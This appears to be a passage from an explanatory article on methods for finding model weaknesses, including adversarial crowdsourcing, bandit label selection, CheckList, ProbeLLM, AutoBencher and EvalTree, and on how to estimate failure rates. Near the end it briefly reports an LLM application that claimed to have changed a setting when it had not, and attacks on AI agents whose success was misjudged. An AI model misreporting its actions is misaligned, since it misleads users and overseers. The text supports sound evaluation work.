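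The 85.8% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common the slice is. If a fifth of the comments were in the slice, a classifier that always answered "no" would be right 80% of the time. The figure is also the highest score on the test data, and the highest score tends to overstate how well a method will do on new data. More importantly, the slices were existing categories, not newly discovered patterns of error. The experiment shows that a few labels can help a program recognise some kinds of comment, but not that the program would find a weakness nobody had suspected.

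Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like Domino could give developers a false sense of security, because a model may fail on important slices that the tool doesn't find. Some of those slices may be missing from the test data. If every patient with a collapsed lung in the test data had a chest drain, no method of grouping the results could show how the model does on collapsed-lung patients without a drain.

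## Searching for failures by writing new cases

Testing a model on kinds of X-ray missing from the test set requires new images, but anyone can write a new case for a language model in a minute. The hard part is choosing which cases to write, and the model's confidence is a poor guide. Developers often ask people to check the cases on which a model is unsure. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* points out that confident errors then go unseen, because nobody checks the cases on which the model is certain.

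### Paying people to beat the model

In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) studied classifiers that keep advertisements off objectionable web pages. Random checks are an impractical way to find such a classifier's worst errors. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the classifier is right on 95% of both kinds of page. Among 20,000 random pages, about 20 would contain hate speech, and the classifier would miss about one of them. A reviewer would have to read all 20,000 to be sure of finding it, and would also find about 1,000 harmless pages that the classifier had wrongly flagged.

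The researchers instead paid people online to submit pages that the classifier would get wrong. The reward rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer, up to 50 cents. At first, participants waited up to a few hours to learn whether they had succeeded, so the researchers began showing them the classifier's answer immediately. Participants then mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were easier to find, so the researchers set a separate task for each kind of error.

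In the final version, 27% of the pages submitted for hate speech were classifier errors, compared with 9% in a conventional check that sampled pages from every level of confidence. For adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. A quarter of the errors that players found were objectionable pages that the classifier had labeled harmless with 100% confidence, while the conventional check mostly found near misses. Attenberg and colleagues also concluded that the players' finds came from whole areas that the classifier had missed, rather than being isolated oddities. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* later added guidance for players, in the form of simple rules that approximate when a model is confident.

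### Spending a limited number of labels

Sometimes many new cases already exist but lack correct answers. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, asked how to find a model's confident errors among such cases when an expert can label only some of them. In their main example, a model is trained on pictures of black dogs and non-black cats, so it confidently calls a white dog a cat.

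Their method first divides the cases into groups that have similar features and on which the model reported similar confidence. It then treats the choice of where to spend the next label as a bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler with a limited number of coins faces several machines with unknown payouts, and has to divide the coins between trying machines out and playing the best one so far. Here each group is a machine, each label is a coin and each error is a payout. A standard rule gives every group a score and picks the highest:

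score = share of errors found so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of labels used and n is the number used on that group. The second term is large for groups the expert has hardly looked at. In this invented example, the model classified every picture as a cat, and the expert has labelled 20 of them.

| Group | Labels spent | Errors found | Share of errors | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
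| White, floppy ears | 8 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.37 |
| White, pointed ears | 8 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Brown | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.22 | 1.47 |

The rule next selects a brown animal to label, although the white animals with floppy ears have produced more errors. If that picture does show a cat, the brown group's score drops to 1.30 and the rule then selects from the floppy-eared group. Lakkaraju and colleagues adapted the rule by subtracting the cost of each label. They also gave older results less weight as a group shrank, because each picture needs only one label.

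The researchers tested the method on 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs, letting it request labels for 20% of the pictures that the model confidently called cats. It requested many labels for brown dogs and for white chihuahuas, until it had labelled all the chihuahuas, but few for white cats. It found errors more efficiently than choosing pictures at random, those the model was least sure of, or those least like the training data. The researchers had created this weakness by removing such dogs from the training data, so the errors were bound to cluster. If errors are spread evenly across groups of pictures, the method does no better than chance.

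### Testing one ability at a time

*Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) borrows an idea from software testing. Developers using the tool, CheckList, go through a list of abilities, such as handling negation or names, and write up to three kinds of test for each. The first uses simple sentences with a known answer. The second makes a change that should not affect the output, such as replacing one city with another. The third makes a change that should move the output in a known direction. The second and third kinds work even when nobody knows the right answer for the original sentence.

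A developer can turn a sentence such as "I didn't love the food" into a template with blanks for the negation, the verb and the thing, and a program then fills in every combination to make hundreds of cases. The researchers tested programs that judge whether a text is positive or negative. A version of the language model BERT was right on 92.7% of a standard test but failed 74% of cases like "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." Commercial systems from Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed between 98% and 100% of them. These systems are long out of date, but an experiment with developers is still relevant. Those who used CheckList found almost three times as many faults as those who did not. But CheckList helps only with abilities that somebody thinks of testing, and language models now have far more abilities than anyone can list.

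### How ProbeLLM searches

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, hand the whole job to language models. Their program looks for weaknesses in a target model as follows:

1. It collects some questions from an existing benchmark that the target gets wrong.
2. It chooses between a broad search for new topics and a local search around a known failure, and then picks an earlier question to build on.
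3. A language model writes a new question and works out a reference answer.
4. The target answers the question, and a language model compares its answer with the reference.
5. The program records the result and goes back to step 2, until it has used up its budget of 100 new questions per benchmark.

The questions form a tree, in which each new question hangs from the one it builds on. The program works down the tree by choosing, at each fork, the question with the highest score:

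score = E/N + β√(log M / N)

N is the number of new questions the program has already written below this one, E is how many of them the target got wrong, and M is the value of N for the question one level up. This is the bandit rule again, and a higher β favours less explored branches. The same rule chooses between the broad and the local search, so the broad search's share of the effort varied from 12% to 82%, depending on the target, the benchmark and the model that wrote the questions.

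In the broad search, the program groups the existing questions by topic, picks a typical one from each group and tells the writer to produce a question unlike any of them. In the local search, the writer keeps the topic and changes details such as names or quantities. A question the target fails is useful only if the reference answer is right, so the writer can run Python code and search the web to work out that answer. Needing a reference answer also limits ProbeLLM to questions that have a definite one. It can test whether an adviser calculates a dose correctly, but not yet whether the adviser should have asked why the patient wants the drug.

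The program then groups failures into failure modes, or recurring patterns of error. A language model describes what went wrong in each failed answer, and the program computes a single embedding of the question and this description. Failures on different subjects can therefore end up close together if the mistakes are similar. A clustering program finds dense groups and leaves out failures that don't fit any of them. Finally, a language model names the pattern in each group. It sees typical failures from the group, as well as failures at its edge paired with the most similar questions that the target got right. Those successes should prevent overly broad descriptions, such as one that attributes errors on a few photographs of rackets to clay courts.

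One pattern concerned database design. The target stored authors' names in the books table even though it had created a separate authors table, so anyone correcting a name would have to do it twice.

Huang and colleagues grouped the failures from the fixed benchmarks in the same way for comparison:

| Target model | Failure modes, fixed benchmarks | Average size | Failure modes, ProbeLLM | Average size |
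|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4 | 30 | 10 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 60 | 19 | 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 114 | 11 | 14 |
| Ministral 14B | 6 | 25 | 18 | 11 |

ProbeLLM did not get its higher counts just by collecting more failures. For Llama, for example, the groups contain about 240 failures whether they come from ProbeLLM or the benchmarks. But ProbeLLM's local search produces close variations of questions the target has failed, and these almost inevitably form small, dense groups. Some of the 19 failure modes may therefore each consist of one hard question and its variations. The researchers also mixed equal numbers of failures from ProbeLLM and the benchmarks and grouped them together. Few groups contained failures from both, which suggests that ProbeLLM reaches areas the benchmarks don't cover, but doesn't show how common or important those areas are.

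### Searching by topic or by ability

*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) searches over topics instead of single questions. A language model proposes five topics, writes about 50 questions on each, and measures how accurately the target model answers them before proposing five more. After eight rounds, the program picks the best topic by three criteria: how hard it is for even the best model, how much the models' scores differ, and how poorly results on existing tests predict those scores. The last criterion is the most useful for finding blind spots, because it favors topics where a generally strong model does unexpectedly badly. For instance, Google's Gemini Pro ranked about sixth among the tested models on economics but sixteenth on Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford.

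For questions of fact, the program considers only topics whose Wikipedia article has at least 500,000 views, so it can't find failures just by asking about trivia. Each topic is already a describable slice, so failures don't need to be grouped afterwards. The disadvantage is that errors that occur across topics, such as overlooking a "not", will be spread thinly over all of them.

EvalTree (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) can show where new test questions are needed, though it doesn't write them. A language model labels each question in an existing benchmark with the ability it requires. The program then sorts these labels into a tree, from broad abilities to narrow ones, and checks at each branch whether the evaluated model's accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold. It reports a branch only if all its sufficiently large sub-branches are also weak. If a model is bad at abstract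 algebra but good at arithmetic, the report should name abstract algebra rather than algebra as a whole. GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of problems about combinations and arrangements but 49.1% of those that used trigonometry to analyse shapes.

The program does not correct for testing many branches, but Zeng and colleagues checked its findings on questions it had not used. Accuracy on new questions from the weak branches was generally below the threshold too. ProbeLLM and AutoBencher would benefit from the same check.

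Several methods from 2026 train or instruct one model to keep looking for another's weaknesses. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) rewards a question-writing model for questions that the target fails. The trained model found 126 failures, compared with 109 for the best method without such training, and it moved on to more complex questions once it had exploited the basic weaknesses. In *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026), a stronger model tests a small one and keeps a catalogue of its weaknesses. The developers started the catalogue with their own guesses. Over successive rounds, the search rewrote every guess and added kinds of failure they hadn't listed, such as gibberish arithmetic. *FATE-VLA* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that control robots. It learns from past failures which new situations are likely to cause more.

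### When the test is wrong

A search that rewards failures also rewards mistakes in the test. If the writer misunderstands a topic and supplies wrong reference answers, a target that answers correctly will be marked wrong on every question about it, and the search will produce more such questions.

Five people checked a sample from ProbeLLM and judged 93.6% of the reference answers correct. If the other 6.4% were wrong and spread evenly, they could account for 64 failures in 1,000 questions. Llama 3.1 8B failed 86% of the questions that grew out of one general-knowledge benchmark, so wrong reference answers would explain at most 7% of its failures. DeepSeek V3.2 failed 36%, so they could explain up to 18%. Better advisers fail less often, so errors in the test can make up a larger share of their apparent failures. AutoBencher's error rate was about 5%, even though its question writer could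 consult Wikipedia articles and mathematical software that the tested models could not.

The failure rate also depends heavily on which model writes the questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 31% of ProbeLLM's questions when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them and 56% when the older Llama 3.3 70B did. Llama may have found more of Gemini's weaknesses, but a less capable writer may also have supplied more wrong reference answers. Huang and colleagues did not report the human checks separately for each writer, so their results don't show how much each factor contributed.

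A model that writes test cases can miss failures if it shares the target's blind spot. It may never write a case on the topic, or it may give the same wrong answer as the target and count it as correct. *Silencer* (2025) found that models generally do better on tests they wrote, with an average advantage of 0.103 on one task and 0.058 on another, where zero would mean no advantage. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) warns that using one model both to write and to mark the test may combine two biases. Using a writer from another company is only a partial remedy, because models often share errors. It is safer to create the answer before the question, as CheckList's templates do. For example, if a program draws a picture with seven mugs, the correct count is known even if the writer and the target would both miscount them.

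Automatic marking can fail badly when there is no reference answer. Saban (2026), in *FailureScope*, examined 630 records of attacks on AI agents and found that the success rates reported by a language model differed from the actual rates by 73 to 100 percentage points. In one kind of failure described in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026), the application confirmed that it had changed a setting when it had not, so a marker that read only the reply would have counted it as a success. A check also finds only the kind of error it looks for. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, studied eight flawed proofs by a mid-range model. All eight relied on an unjustified claim, but checking their citations could not reveal this, and a language model instructed to look for such claims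 caught only four.

People's judgements can mislead as well. EvalTree showed that GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models on one group of conversations from a public site where users vote for the better of two answers. Many of those conversations contained toxic requests, and voters preferred the models that complied.

### From selected failures to a failure rate

Even if every failure is real, the share of failures in a search is almost no guide to how often the adviser fails in use. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* could correct for this exactly because it knew how likely its search was to pick each version of a problem, but nobody knows how likely a language model is to write a particular question. A developer can still make the correction by multiplying the adviser's error rate on each slice of questions by that slice's share of real questions, then adding up the results. The shares come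 from a random sample of real questions, and the error rates come from fresh cases chosen without regard to whether the adviser gets them right. As an example with invented figures, suppose a search tests an adviser for pharmacists and finds two weaknesses.

| Kind of question | Error rate | Share of the search | Failures per 1,000 in the search | Share of real use | Errors per 10,000 in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
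| Doses for premature babies | 50% | 50% | 250 | 1% | 50 |
| Switching between two drugs | 30% | 30% | 90 | 4% | 120 |
| Everything else | 3% | 20% | 6 | 95% | 285 |
| Total | | | 346 | | 455 |

The adviser fails 34.6% of the questions in the search but only about 4.6% of those users ask. The search found almost three times as many failures on premature babies as on switching drugs, yet switching drugs leads to more than twice as many errors in practice. A developer might still fix the doses for premature babies first, because an error there is likely to do more harm.

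The estimate is only as accurate as the shares, which are hard to measure for rare slices. If 1% of real questions are about premature babies, and the program that sorts them wrongly adds 1% of the other questions to that group, it will report a share of about 2%. The last row needs its own random sample because it includes every weakness the search missed.

### Testing in real use

Before anyone relies on an adviser, a hospital can test it silently on real cases. The adviser receives each case and the hospital records its advice, but the staff decide without seeing it. The test covers the real mix of cases, including kinds that no test writer thought of, and automation bias can't affect the comparison between the advice and the staff's decisions.

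Reviewing every case would take too long, but the hospital can concentrate on cases where the adviser and the person in the earlier worked example disagree. If the two judge independently, they disagree in 1,460 of 10,000 yes-or-no cases and are both wrong in about 70. Reviewing all the disagreements reveals 530 of the adviser's 600 errors. The hospital also reviews a random 5% of the 8,540 agreements, which should reveal three or four more errors. Each of these counts as 20 errors, because the hospital reviews one agreement in 20, so the estimated total is about 600. In total, the hospital reviews fewer than 1,900 cases.

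Reviewing the cases where the adviser and the person disagree reveals 85% of the adviser's errors in its weak slice, far more than reviewing its disagreements with a second adviser that has the same weakness. But the reviewer still needs to establish the right answer, which can be impossible if the patient went home and never came back. Rare slices also take longer to collect. At 40 cases a day, it takes under a month to collect 30 cases from a slice that makes up 3% of the total, but about two years if the slice makes up 0.1%.

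Incident reports can reveal a rare weakness sooner, since they come from many places at once. They can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody counts the cases that went well, and they cover only errors that somebody notices. Attenberg and colleagues contrast credit-card fraud, which customers eventually report, with a hateful page that slips past a filter, which usually nobody reports. Still, a single report can be a good place to start a search. ProbeLLM accepts any question as a seed, so a developer could enter the reported case and see whether the adviser also fails on variations of it.

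Developers need to repeat all this after an update. Old failures show whether known weaknesses have returned, but a developer may have trained the new version on those cases, so fresh cases that fit the same descriptions are a better test. Developers also need to run a new search, because known cases can miss remaining weaknesses. It took a newly trained attacker to show that the repaired KataGo was still vulnerable. When Huang and colleagues ran ProbeLLM on successive models, the average error rate fell from 75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 29% for GPT-5.2, and the number of failure modes fell from 16 to 5. In the Mistral family, the error rate fell from 81% for a 2023 model to 57% for a December 2025 model, but both had 16 failure modes. ProbeLLM generates different questions for each model, so these figures don't measure progress on a common test. One of GPT-5.2's remaining weaknesses was a narrow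 topic in spectroscopy, which a test built around GPT-3.5's mistakes would probably not have included.
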